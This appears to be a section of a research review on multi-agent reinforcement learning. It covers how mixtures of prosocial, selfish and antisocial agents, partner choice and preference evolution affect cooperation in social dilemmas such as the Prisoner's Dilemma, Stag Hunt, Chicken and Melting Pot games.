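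Variations on the experiment support the idea that agents must be able to learn something from their partner's behaviour. When both agents received the same noisy information, they never learned to reciprocate and ended in mutual defection. When the errors were equally large but drawn independently for each agent, the agents cooperated, but they often kept cooperating with a partner that always defected. Reciprocity also failed to emerge when agents in a group shared rewards almost equally and knew this for certain. It was more stable when an earlier version of a policy took an agent's place 10% of the time during training.

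Baker also tested whether agents would act on what they had seen a partner do to someone else. Three agents took turns playing in pairs while the third watched. In the test, the agent under study watched until the last round, then played for the first time, with a partner that always cooperated or always defected. It usually treated cooperators and defectors differently. Agents trained without uncertainty never learned to do this.

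Baker's experiment differs from the one by Madhushani and colleagues in several ways. Baker's agents kept learning together, their preferences changed every episode, and the uncertainty gave them a reason to watch what others did. The partners in the later experiment had fixed orientations and frozen policies. Neither study changed these features one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most. Baker's evidence is also narrower in one respect, since the strangers in the Prisoner's Dilemma tests either always cooperated or always defected, which makes them easier to deal with than the retaliating partners in Melting Pot.

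The method also worked in Cleanup and Harvest, where the groups' collective returns were comparable to those in earlier work. Random preferences were enough there, and making the agents uncertain about them made no difference. However, Baker reports only how the agents did within these groups, not how they dealt with strangers.

Learning to tell partners apart can also lead agents to exclude some of them. In Oasis, a survival game with three agents and enough food for two, agents trained with high uncertainty tended to form a pair and keep the third away from the food. In some episodes, one agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths.

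### More partners without different preferences

A larger population can add variety even if all its agents have the same reward. In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021) trained populations of one, two, four and eight agents in four games. They measured variety by the probability that two agents drawn from the population would choose different actions in the same situation. In every game, larger populations were more varied by this measure.

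They then tested whether this variety helped agents play with members of other populations. In HarvestPatch, for example, they put one agent from one population with five from another.

| Game | Type of game | Effect of a larger training population |
|---|---|---|
| HarvestPatch | mixed motives, six players | none found (p = 1.0) |
| Traffic Navigation | coordination, eight players | none found (p = 1.0) |
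| Overcooked | shared reward, two players | higher reward (p = 0.008) |
| Capture the Flag | two teams of two | higher skill rating, from 751 to 1,123 |

In Capture the Flag, the difference in rating implies that agents from a population of eight would beat agents that had trained only with themselves about nine times out of ten. Doubling the population to 16 raised the rating by only 22 points, which implies that agents from the larger population would beat those from the population of eight about 53% of the time.

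Population size had no detectable effect on rewards in HarvestPatch, the game closest to the subject of this report. These agents had no social orientation, so a larger population may have added variety in how agents moved around the orchard but not in how they treated others. McKee and colleagues acknowledge that different actions can lead to the same strategic outcome. The strangers had also trained by the same method as the agents they met, so they may not have differed much from those agents' training partners.

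In a separate HarvestPatch comparison that did use orientations, populations of four agents with mixed SVO angles varied significantly more in their actions than populations without orientations (p < 0.001), while populations whose agents all had the same angle did not (p = 0.99). This confirms that mixing orientations makes agents' behavior more varied, but McKee and colleagues do not report whether it helped the agents earn more reward with strangers.

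Varying the maps had a clearer effect. Agents trained on one map often did badly on new ones, but after training on about 1,000 maps they did almost as well on new maps as on familiar ones. In HarvestPatch, however, agents earned most when they had trained on few maps and played with a group that had trained on many, and least in the reverse case. In a game with mixed motives, better training can therefore benefit an agent's partners more than the agent itself.

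Later work on shared-reward games also finds that training partners must differ in what they do. In *PopGen* (2026), agents trained by fictitious co-play earned nothing with their worst partners in the cooking game Overcooked. Most of their training partners concentrated on fetching onions, even though those partners came from different training runs. Larger and more varied populations raised the lowest team reward. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) found that training on many tasks with the same partner can also improve play with new partners. In these games everyone wants the same outcome, so the results do not show how an agent would learn to deal with partners that may exploit it.

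### What the Melting Pot contest rewarded

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 contest that tested many methods against the same unfamiliar partners. Teams submitted agents for four games: Clean Up, an eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma, a berry-growing game called Allelopathic Harvest and a game about claiming territory. Teams could practise on 22 public scenarios, and the organisers then tested the agents on 51 hidden ones. Eight of the 23 teams in the final beat the best earlier baseline.

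The winning entry used hand-written rules instead of a learned policy. In Clean Up, its agents walked to the west wall at the start and lined up. At step 35, the two nearest the water became cleaners and the others picked apples. Agents from the same team could coordinate this way because they all followed the same rules. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, its agents preferred to collect the red resources, which stand for defection.

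One of the top six entries, by a team called MeltingTeam, did use something like mixed orientations. The team gave its agents prosocial and antisocial "personas", which added a positive or negative weight on the population's average reward. Each agent picked a persona at random at the start of an episode. This random choice resembles Baker's changing preferences more than the fixed angles of the SVO experiments. The team also used shared rewards, bonuses designed for each game and other changes. Trivedi and colleagues report no test of the personas alone, so we cannot tell how much they contributed.

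Two teams also tried training with more varied partners, though not in controlled experiments. The team called rookie found that its agents did better in Clean Up and Allelopathic Harvest after it added computer-controlled players that collected food. MeltingTeam added ready-made agents from the public test scenarios and found that this slowed training without helping much.

The contest also showed that an agent can score well with strangers without cooperating with them. Many of the top teams' agents, especially those that followed hand-written rules, left the background players with low returns. In the territory game, two agents from the same team worked together to eliminate the only stranger and then divided its land. Several teams had programmed their agents to recognise one another, for example by making a set sequence of opening moves. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that future contests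 should also measure what happens to the background players.

Researchers still use Melting Pot to test how agents deal with unfamiliar populations. *Bidirectional Distillation* (2025) evaluates a training method on five Melting Pot tasks, including social dilemmas. The method tries to expose agents to a wider range of behaviour by maximising a statistical measure of difference, but it was not designed to compare mixed orientations with uniform ones.

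*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the organisers' next contest, which used language models. All 25 teams had to use the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and wrote code that controlled how it remembered and reasoned about events. The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from the worst possible result to the best, and only five agents clearly beat a simple baseline designed to act rationally. The teams did not train the model, so the contest provides no evidence about training with mixed partners. However, several participants reported much higher scores in the practice scenarios than in the final ones, which Smith and colleagues consider a possible sign of overfitting.

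## Who gains and who loses inside a mixed population?

Prosocial agents often raise the total return of a mixed group while earning less than its selfish members. They lose most in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a selfish partner always gains by defecting. In Stag Hunt, they can benefit by getting a partner to cooperate. Partner choice can make cooperation advantageous even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but only if enough agents prefer cooperative partners.

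Hughes and colleagues separate the two kinds of return by measuring what an average cooperator and an average defector earn for each possible number of cooperators. If $\ell$ of $N$ players cooperate and the two averages are $R_c(\ell)$ and $R_d(\ell)$, the group earns

$$\ell\,R_c(\ell) + (N-\ell)\,R_d(\ell).$$

This total can grow as more players cooperate, even if each cooperator would earn more by defecting. To estimate the averages in Cleanup, Hughes and colleagues removed some agents' ability to clean. In Harvest, they stopped some agents from picking apples where few were left. Both games met their definition of a social dilemma.

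The orchard experiments with mixed orientations show a similar gap. In the two populations that McKee and colleagues examined closely, agents with higher SVO angles had higher observed reward angles, so they earned less relative to their partners. The gap was probably moderate, because mixtures with the same mean angle shared their rewards fairly equally.

### One prosocial agent in a Stag Hunt

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, asked whether someone who controls only one agent in a pair should make it prosocial. Their agent's reward is

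$$U_i = (1-\alpha)R_i + \alpha R_j,$$

so $\alpha = 0.5$ corresponds to an angle of 45° under the weighted sum.

In their matrix game, two agents that hunt together get 2 points each, and an agent that forages gets 1 whatever its partner does. An agent that hunts alone gets less, and the researchers varied how much less. When it gets −2, a selfish agent hunts only if it estimates that its partner is at least 75% likely to hunt. For an agent with $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold falls to 37.5%, because it also counts what its partner would lose by hunting alone.

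Each agent starts with a belief about its partner and revises it after every round. If both beliefs start above the agents' thresholds, both agents hunt, become more confident, and settle on hunting. If both start below, they settle on foraging. Otherwise, the result depends on how fast each agent learns. The table gives the share of starting points in each case if initial beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

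| Pair | Certain to hunt | Certain to forage | Depends on learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 6% | 56% | 38% |
| One prosocial | 16% | 28% | 56% |
| Both prosocial | 39% | 14% | 47% |

Making one agent prosocial halves the share of starting points that must end in foraging. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that the set of starting points leading to joint hunting grows as either player's $\alpha$ increases. When they trained pairs of agents on the matrix game with reinforcement learning, one prosocial agent was almost as effective as two. The prosocial agent's own payoff also rises, because joint hunting is the best outcome for both players.

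The effect weakens in larger groups. When four agents each played only with a central fifth agent, making the central agent prosocial greatly improved the chance that all five would hunt. A single agent had little influence when every agent played with every other. In another five-player game, each player's effort reduces its own reward, but the benefit it receives depends on the lowest effort in the group. Groups coordinated poorly in this game even when all the players were prosocial.

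The outcome also depends on whether the partner can discover cooperation by chance. In one two-player grid game, plants are worth more to both players if left to ripen, and one patient agent made it easier for the other to learn patience. In another, a stag chases the nearest agent. While exploring, that agent tends to run into the stag alone, so even a prosocial agent learns to avoid it. Peysakhovich and Lerer add that an agent should play selfishly if its partner adapts too little, and that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma.

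### Who exploits whom in pairs

Such exploitation was complete in the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023). The experiments covered every pairing of six kinds of agent, one selfish and five with moral rewards. A utilitarian agent receives the sum of both players' payoffs. A deontological agent loses 5 points if it defects against a partner that cooperated in the previous round. A kindness agent gains 5 points whenever it cooperates. An equality agent receives more the closer the two payoffs are, and a mixed agent combines equality with kindness.

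Each pair played 10,000 rounds, and the researchers repeated this 100 times. The utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed agents learned to cooperate with every partner in all three games. The table shows the results when one of these four played with a selfish agent, with payoffs estimated from the reported percentages.

| Game | Both cooperate | Selfish agent defects alone | Selfish agent's average payoff | Partner's average payoff |
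|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0% | 100% | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma (Chicken) | about 43% | about 57% | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| Stag Hunt | at least 55% | up to 43% | about 4.6 | about 3.3 |

In this Prisoner's Dilemma, two selfish agents defect and get 2 points each. Replacing one of them with a utilitarian raises the pair's total from 4 to 5, but the selfish partner gets 4 of those points and the utilitarian gets 1, one less than the agent it replaced.

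In Stag Hunt, a selfish agent that defects against a cooperator also hurts itself, because it gets 4 points instead of the 5 it would get by cooperating. Even with a steadily cooperating partner, the selfish agent failed to learn this in up to 43% of runs. One possible reason is that training began with random moves. Against a partner that moves at random, cooperating and defecting both earn 3 points on average, so early experience favours neither.

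Equality agents defended themselves better. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they always ended in mutual defection with selfish partners, which gave each player 2 points. But they also defected against the four cooperative types in 15–20% of runs, and two equality agents ended in mutual defection half the time. With longer training they slowly learned to cooperate fully, so some of this exploitation happened because they had not finished learning. Agents that combined equality and kindness in equal parts had no such protection, because they behaved just like kindness agents.

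### Nine rewards and their SVO angles

In a later experiment, *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) put these agents into populations and added antisocial counterparts, using nine types of reward. In the table, $r$ is the agent's own payoff from a game and $o$ is its partner's. The last column gives the equivalent angle under the weighted sum, where one exists.

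| Type | Reward from one game | SVO angle |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | $r$ | 0° |
| Utilitarian | $r + o$ | 45° |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting if the partner's last move was to cooperate, otherwise 0 | none |
| Equality | $1 - \lvert r-o\rvert/(r+o)$ | none |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 | none |
| Anti-utilitarian | $-(r+o)$ | −135° |
| Malicious deontological | 5 for defecting if the partner's last move was to cooperate, otherwise 0 | none |
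| Inequality | $\lvert r-o\rvert/(r+o)$ | none |
| Aggression | 5 for defecting, otherwise 0 | none |

Only three of the nine agent types have an angle on the social value orientation ring. The anti-utilitarian is opposite the utilitarian and would give up some of its own payoff to lower its partner's. It differs from a pure competitor, at −45°, which seeks a high payoff for itself.

Four of the other rewards depend on moves, not payoffs, so no weighting of payoffs can reproduce them. The equality reward depends on payoffs, but it is the same whether both players get 3 or both get 1. It is closer to the target-angle reward. If $\theta$ is the observed reward angle, the formula in the table equals $1 - \lvert\tan(45^\circ - \theta)\rvert$, which is highest when the split is equal. An equality agent is therefore like a target-angle agent at 45° that gets no reward for its own payoff. An inequality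 agent's reward is highest when either player gets everything.

### Sixteen agents that choose their partners

The game was again a Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation gave each player 3 points and mutual defection gave each 1, while a lone defector got 4 and its partner got 0. In every episode, each of 16 agents chose one of the others and played a single round with it. An agent could see only the last move of each possible partner. It had one neural network for choosing a partner and another for deciding whether to cooperate, and both learned from the same reward. Agents chose a random partner 10% of the time and a random move 5% of the time.

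Tennant and colleagues trained nine populations for 30,000 episodes, with 20 runs of each. Every population had eight agents of one type and one of each of the other eight types. Populations with a prosocial majority type therefore had eleven prosocial agents, four antisocial ones and one selfish one.

Cooperation was highest in populations with a utilitarian or kindness majority, at about 70% by the end. Eleven of the sixteen agents (69%) in these populations were prosocial, so they could have produced nearly all of this cooperation without changing how the others behaved. Cooperation was about 60% with a deontological majority, lower with an equality or inequality majority, and lowest with an anti-utilitarian majority.

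Of the two most cooperative populations, the one with a utilitarian majority stayed at about 60% cooperation for 10,000 episodes before the rate rose. In the one with a kindness majority, cooperation rose early, fell back to 60% at around episode 9,000 and then recovered. According to Tennant and colleagues, the kindness agents defected for a time because defecting at that stage made other agents more likely to choose them. The kindness agents settled on cooperation once many agents had learned to avoid defectors.

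Selfish agents usually learned to defect in almost every game. The main exception was the population with an equality majority, where the lone selfish agent cooperated close to 40% of the time. With a utilitarian majority, the selfish agent cooperated more than usual at first, but its cooperation rate fell to 10% in the second half of training.

The equality reward suggests a reason for this difference. An equality agent gets 1 if both players make the same move and 0 if they make different moves. It therefore has a reason to match the move it expects from its partner, and its only evidence is the partner's last move. This gives a selfish partner an incentive to maintain a record of cooperation. A utilitarian agent gains by cooperating whatever its partner does, so a partner's defection gives it no reason to defect in return.

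Equality agents made the selfish agent more cooperative than utilitarian agents did, but their population as a whole cooperated less. The equality agents themselves cooperated only about 40% of the time, and equal outcomes in their population came from mutual defection as often as from mutual cooperation.

### Returns by type

Over the full training period, selfish and antisocial agents generally earned more points from the game than prosocial ones. Deontological agents earned the least. When they were the majority, most moves were cooperative, but the lower payoff in each pair averaged between 0.5 and 1 point. It averaged about 1.5 when utilitarian or kindness agents were the majority.

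This happened because the deontological agents tended to choose the anti-utilitarian and aggression agents as partners, which then defected against them. Tennant and colleagues explain that an agent can break the norm only by defecting against a partner that has cooperated, so choosing a defector is the safest option.

This incentive was small. An agent that always means to cooperate but moves at random 5% of the time will defect by accident in 2.5% of games. These accidents reduce its reward by an average of 0.125 points per game against partners that last cooperated, but not at all against partners that last defected. Because the reward ignores the points lost to exploitation, this small difference is enough to make defectors the better choice.

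The defectors gained a lot from this. If all eight deontological agents split their choices evenly between the anti-utilitarian and the aggression agent, each of those two would play four extra games per episode and earn 16 extra points. The deontological agents would get nothing from the games they started. They still scored well on their own reward, so a researcher who looked only at that reward would miss the problem.

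The anti-utilitarian agent, by contrast, earned many points but did badly on its own reward, which is higher when the two players' total payoff is lower. Exploiting a cooperator produces a total of 4 points, while mutual defection produces only 2. The agent preferred the aggression agent as a partner and avoided deontological agents, but it could not refuse the deontological agents that chose it, and these cooperated.

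Among the other antisocial types, anti-utilitarian and aggression majorities produced mostly mutual defection, so payoffs were low but fairly equal, while malicious deontological and inequality majorities produced more exploitation and less equal payoffs. Malicious deontological agents sometimes cooperated, probably because this helped them get chosen as partners. They sought out deontological and kindness agents and avoided selfish ones, which offered too few chances to defect against a cooperator.

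When selfish agents were the majority, most other types chose them as partners about as often as they chose any other agent, even though selfish agents defected. But selfish agents often chose deontological, kindness, utilitarian and inequality agents, which they could exploit, so being chosen often did not guarantee a good return.

### How partner choice changes the payoff to cooperating

Partner choice affects how many games an agent plays as well as whom it plays with. Suppose a share $x$ of a large population always cooperates and the rest always defect. Each agent starts one game per episode, with the payoffs used in the population experiment. If all agents pick partners at random, each also plays an average of one game that another agent starts. A cooperator then earns $6x$ on average and a defector earns $6x + 2$, so defectors are 2 points ahead for any value of $x$.

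Now suppose that every agent picks a cooperator. A cooperator gets 3 points from the game it starts, and on average one other cooperator picks it, for another 3. Defectors pick it too, but those games earn it nothing. A defector gets 4 points from the game it starts, and nobody picks it. Cooperators now earn 6 and defectors earn 4, even if cooperators are a small minority. (There must be at least two of them, since a lone cooperator has nobody to cooperate with.)

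*Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) showed that selfish learners can reach cooperation through partner choice. The later population experiment adopted its procedure and payoffs, but in this earlier study all the agents were selfish. With random partners, the agents learned to defect and kept defecting. With partner choice, they first defected, then learned to pick cooperators and exploit them, and then learned to retaliate. After about 15,000 episodes, most games ended in mutual cooperation and most agents played tit-for-tat.

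The best strategy changed during training. Around episode 2,500, unconditional cooperators received most of the selections but earned about the same as everyone else, because the agents that picked them usually defected. Later, as tit-for-tat spread, unconditional cooperators earned the most, unconditional defectors earned the least, and inequality was greatest.

Tit-for-tat agents earned less than unconditional cooperators because retaliation damaged their reputation. After an agent punishes a defector, its last visible move is a defection, so others are less likely to choose it next time. Unconditional cooperators keep their good reputation and still benefit when others discourage defection. Anastassacos and colleagues conclude that cooperation depends on having enough agents that exclude or punish defectors, even though those agents lose some reward by doing so.

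Punishing others need not leave an agent worse off if partners can recognise justified punishment. In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023), agents that could both punish and choose partners came to prefer partners who cooperated and those who punished justifiably. These populations ended up more cooperative than populations with punishment alone, where free-riding fell temporarily and then rose again.

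In the mixed population, the link between cooperating and being chosen by a cooperative partner was much weaker. Selfish agents have a reason to choose cooperators but also to exploit them. Deontological agents cooperate but prefer defectors as partners. The earlier calculation fails in both cases, because a cooperator gains only if the agents that choose it also cooperate.

### Why some variation is necessary

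An agent gains nothing from choosing its partner if all possible partners behave alike. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) formalizes this for selfish agents that differ in how often they cooperate. In its model, cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by $c$ and raises its partner's by $b$. A fixed rule decides whether a pair stays together, and an agent that leaves meets a random new partner.

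Under the rule "stay only if both cooperated", learning favours cooperation over two rounds when

$$b\,\mathrm{Var}(y) - 2c > 0,$$

where $y$ is the probability that a member of the population cooperates. The second term is the cost of cooperating in both rounds. The first is the gain from having a better partner in the second round, which comes from the chance to keep a cooperative one. If everyone has the same $y$, the variance is zero and only the cost remains. The variance of a probability cannot exceed 1/4, so $b$ must be more than eight times $c$. Longer interactions relax this requirement because there is more time to benefit from a good partner.

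The opposite rule, "stay only if both defected", gives the same condition. It keeps pairs of defectors together, so an agent can avoid a lasting partnership with a defector by cooperating. If pairs always stay together or always separate, cooperating doesn't get an agent a better partner, and the population ends up defecting.

Variation can also arise during learning. Russell and colleagues simulated 1,000 agents with $b = 3$ and $c = 0.1$, for which the formula requires a variance above 0.067. Their main starting population had a variance of 0.05, yet a cooperative group formed. In another simulation, all the agents began with a 50% chance of cooperating, and raising the learning rate was enough to create such a group. With a higher learning rate, random differences in the agents' experiences change their behavior more, which increases the variance until partner choice becomes useful.

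The populations divided into agents that nearly always cooperated and agents that nearly always defected. Mixed orientations could supply the necessary variation from the start, without relying on chance, but Russell and colleagues did not test this.

### The share of competitive agents

No experiment described here varied the share of truly competitive agents while keeping the rest of the population the same. McKee and colleagues trained no truly competitive agents, and Madhushani and colleagues put just one mildly competitive agent in each mixed population.

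The nine populations studied by Tennant and colleagues are the nearest substitute. Five of the populations had four antisocial agents out of sixteen, and the other four had eleven. Populations with eleven could be much less cooperative, especially when most of the eleven were anti-utilitarian. But the majority's reward type changed along with the antisocial share, and every population had some antisocial agents, so the results cannot show how much harm the first few do, or whether cooperation declines gradually or collapses at some point as more are added.

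A better test would start with a prosocial population, replace its members one at a time with competitive agents (−45°), and record each type's return. Hughes and colleagues did something similar by varying the number of inequity-averse agents in a group, but the other agents were selfish rather than competitive.

None of the existing antisocial types can substitute well for a competitor when agents can choose partners. An aggression agent also defects in every game, but it gets the same reward from any partner. An anti-utilitarian prefers other defectors. A competitor's reward is proportional to its lead over its partner, which is 4 points against a cooperator and zero against another defector. It would therefore seek out cooperators, and the harm to them could be greater than in any population trained so far.

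## Which mixtures persist when orientations are selected?

The main SVO experiments, by McKee and colleagues and by Madhushani and colleagues, measured what particular mixtures do. They cannot show which mixtures would last if the orientations that earned more became more common, because the researchers chose each agent's angle before training and kept it fixed. A selfish agent that earned far more than its partners gained no imitators, and an altruist that earned nothing stayed in the population.

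Other models do include selection, though few use SVO angles. In most models with selection, cooperation either dies out or spreads to nearly everyone. When a mixture lasts, it is usually of behaviours rather than orientations.

### Variety in behaviour and variety in orientation

Agents with the same orientation can behave differently. For instance, the uniform altruists in the orchard games appear to have split into givers and takers. Different orientations can also lead to the same behavior, as with weighted-sum agents at 60° and 75°, which both always cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

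Selection depends on what agents earn, which depends on their behaviour, so it cannot favour either of two orientations that lead to the same behaviour. If cooperators and defectors coexist for a long time, they may have two different orientations or share one.

### Selection in the three matrix games

A simple example shows when two kinds of behaviour can coexist. Suppose that a large population contains agents that always cooperate and agents that always defect. They meet at random, play one round, and copy each other in proportion to payoff. If $x$ is the share of cooperators, and $f_C$ and $f_D$ are the average payoffs of the two types, the share changes according to the replicator equation, the standard model of this process:

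$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)\,(f_C - f_D).$$

The table applies this calculation to the payoffs in the Melting Pot versions of the games. Madhushani and colleagues used these payoffs but did not do the calculation.

| Game | Cooperator earns | Defector earns | Result of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | $3x$ | $1 + 4x$ | defectors take over |
| Chicken | $2 + x$ | $5x$ | the types coexist at $x = 1/2$ |
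| Stag Hunt | $4x$ | 2 | the type that starts above one half takes over |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defectors earn $1 + x$ points more than cooperators, where $x$ is the share of cooperators, so their lead is greatest when nearly everyone cooperates. As defectors take over, the average payoff falls from almost 3 to 1. In Stag Hunt, a population with 51% cooperators ends with everyone cooperating and earning 4, while one with 49% ends with everyone defecting and earning 2.

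Selection preserves a mixture only in Chicken. Defectors earn more and spread when more than half the population cooperates, and cooperators do when less than half does. The population therefore settles at one half, where both types earn 2.5 points. That is less than the 3 points everyone would earn if all cooperated, or the best possible average of about 3.06, which requires seven cooperators for every defector.

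In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the example implies that selection would remove the agents at 60° and 75° from the populations that Madhushani and colleagues trained. The implication is different in Chicken, where only strongly altruistic or strongly competitive agents always make the same move, while a selfish agent adapts to what others do.

If selfish agents join the altruists and competitors in Chicken and adjust until half of all moves are cooperative, cooperating and defecting each earn 2.5 points on average, so all three orientations do equally well. Selection holds the share of cooperative moves at one half but does not determine which orientations produce them. The population could contain altruists and competitors, or it could consist entirely of selfish agents.

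### Identical learners that become hawks and doves

A simulation shows that such a division can arise among agents with the same objective. Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024), in *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*, trained 200,000 agents in Hawk-Dove, a version of Chicken. Two doves get 1 point each. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 2 points and the dove gets none. Two hawks fight and both lose points. If each loses 1 point, hawks and doves earn the same when half the population are hawks and half are doves.

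At every step, the researchers paired all the agents at random, and each agent changed its probability of playing hawk in the direction that would have earned it more against that partner. All the agents had the same payoffs and learning rule, and started with probabilities spread around one half. Most became almost pure hawks or doves, while the population's average behaviour settled at the mixed equilibrium. A single agent that learned by playing against itself instead mixed the two actions.

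The learning rule helps to explain the split. If an agent plays hawk with probability $p$, its learning step is proportional to

$$p(1-p)\,(Q_{\text{hawk}} - Q_{\text{dove}}),$$

where each $Q$ is the payoff the agent expects from that action. Early on, different partners push agents in different directions. As an agent nears a pure strategy, $p(1-p)$ approaches zero and it almost stops learning. Bouteiller and colleagues give this explanation for a similar split in Rock-Paper-Scissors. In Hawk-Dove, some agents were still changing after 10,000 steps, and it was unclear whether all would eventually adopt a pure strategy.

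The researchers also mixed these learners with more sophisticated ones, which predict how a partner's behaviour will change after the partner's next learning step. The hawks and the doves each ended up with equal numbers of the two kinds of learner, so an agent's role gave no information about how it learned.

In Stag Hunt, all the ordinary learners ended up hunting hare, the safe option, while a population of the more sophisticated learners all hunted stag. The simulation shows that a lasting mixture of hawks and doves doesn't require a mixture of orientations. It cannot show how a mixture of orientations would evolve, because agents changed only their behaviour and there was no selection between objectives.

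### When agents can see one another's preferences

The economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced the indirect evolutionary approach, a theory of how preferences evolve, in 1992. Agents choose actions according to their preferences, but the payoffs they actually receive determine which preferences spread. An altruist may be satisfied with a result that gives its partner 5 points and itself none, but other agents won't imitate it because it earned no points.

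Which mixtures persist depends largely on whether agents can see one another's preferences. *Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) finds that a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with its actual payoffs if preferences are hidden, and must be efficient if they are visible.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, if nobody can recognise an altruist, its partners treat it like everyone else, so it loses points by cooperating and gets nothing in return. If agents can recognise one another, a type that cooperates only with its own kind gets 3 points with its own kind and 1 with defectors, while a defector gets 1 point from everyone. The new type therefore spreads, even when it starts among defectors.

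Dekel and colleagues found that inefficient strict equilibria can be unstable when preferences are visible to any degree, however small. An equilibrium is strict if a player who changes action alone does worse. When preferences are hidden, every strict equilibrium is stable, including mutual defection in Stag Hunt. But suppose that a few agents recognise each other in one out of every twenty of their meetings and then both cooperate. They earn 4 points in those meetings and 2 otherwise, so they do better than the rest of the population.

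The quality of the information matters as well as how often agents receive it. In the model of Dekel and colleagues, an agent sometimes learns its partner's exact preferences. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) showed that if the signal is almost uninformative, all strict equilibria remain stable however often agents receive it. Rare but reliable signals of a partner's orientation can therefore upset an equilibrium that would survive frequent but nearly uninformative ones.

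Selection can also favour aggression when agents can see each other's preferences. *What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) disputes the view that evolution favours agents that maximise their own payoffs. In Chicken, for example, a selfish agent that recognises a committed competitor does best to cooperate, which gives the competitor 5 points and the selfish agent 2. Two competitors both defect and get nothing, while two selfish agents average 2.5 points each if they play the mixed equilibrium.

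If $y$ is the share of competitors, a competitor earns $5(1-y)$ and a selfish agent earns $2.5 - 0.5y$. The two are equal when five-ninths of the population is competitive. This mixture lasts because each type earns more than the other when its share falls below this balance. But everyone earns only about 2.2 points, less than in a population of selfish agents alone. The mixture also depends on there being only two types. If any preference could enter the population, the result of Dekel and colleagues would rule out this mixture as a stable outcome, because it is inefficient.

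An agent can identify its partner without knowing the partner's orientation. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) trained 32 selfish agents that chose partners for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent saw its partner's recent moves, and in some experiments also the partner's identity. When agents saw only the last move, adding identities reduced mutual cooperation to less than 30% of interactions. When they saw the last five or ten moves, mutual cooperation stayed above 50%, and adding identities made no significant difference.

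Son and colleagues explain that a defector needs to learn only which cooperator to exploit, while a popular cooperator must learn to retaliate against many different partners. Their agents all had the same objective, so the experiment concerns learned behaviour, not which preferences survive. Still, it suggests that the theoretical benefits of visibility depend on what agents can see.

### When like meets like

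Cooperative types can also survive without recognising anyone if they meet their own kind often enough. Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent meets its own type with probability $r$ and a random member of the population otherwise. With the Melting Pot payoffs, a cooperator's lead over a defector is then

$$3r - 1 - (1-r)x.$$

A few cooperators can spread among defectors if $r$ is above 1/3, and cooperators take over completely if $r$ is above 1/2. Between these values, the two types coexist. At $r = 0.4$, for instance, selection leads to a population that is one-third cooperators, in which both types earn 1.8 points. Moderate assortative matching can therefore preserve a mixture even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where random matching would eliminate one of the types.

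Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull combined hidden preferences with assortative matching in *Homo Moralis*. The type named in the title gives some weight to its own payoff and some to the payoff it would get if its partner made the same choice. Valuing that second payoff is different from caring about the partner's payoff, so it has no SVO angle. Selection can favor this type because an agent that often meets its own type will often have a partner who makes the same choice.

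### Evolving rewards in the orchard

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, brought selection into Cleanup and Harvest. They trained a population of 50 agents and drew five at a time for each episode of 1,000 steps. Each agent received its reward from the game plus an additional reward from a very small neural network:

$$r_i = r_i^{E} + u(f_i).$$

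Here $r_i^{E}$ is the reward from the game, $f_i$ lists how much each player has earned recently, and $u$ is the network, which turns that list into a single number. The network has only two hidden units, and its weights determine how the agent values those earnings. It serves as the agent's orientation, but it can represent preferences that a single angle cannot.

Learning and selection worked at different speeds. Each agent learned a policy under its current reward network during its lifetime. Periodically, successful agents passed on their policies and reward networks, with small random changes to the reward networks. The researchers measured success by the points an agent earned in the game, excluding the additional reward, so an agent could not spread merely by having a reward that was easy to satisfy.

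They compared several arrangements:

| Reward network | Grouping | Result in Cleanup | Result in Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | random | return near 0 | return of about 400 |
| one per agent | random | no better | moderately better |
| none | by cooperativeness | no better | no better |
| one per agent | by cooperativeness | very high return | very high return |
| one shared by the group | random | very high return | very high return |

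When each agent had its own network and groups were random, the networks tended to evolve to be selfish. This is the same problem as in the Prisoner's Dilemma example. Random grouping gives cleaners and non-cleaners equally good partners on average, but cleaners have less time to pick apples, so they earn less and leave fewer copies.

Assortative matching removed this disadvantage. Wang and colleagues grouped agents of similar rank, ranking them in Cleanup by how many steps they had spent cleaning in their last episode and in Harvest by how far their return fell below the average. Cooperators then shared the benefits mainly with other cooperators. Grouping worked only when agents also had reward networks, so both the grouping and the evolving preferences were necessary.

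The sorting relied on a direct measure of cooperation, which agents in these games do not normally have and which no agent could fake. The measure for Harvest is also imperfect, because an agent may earn less than average through poor play rather than restraint.

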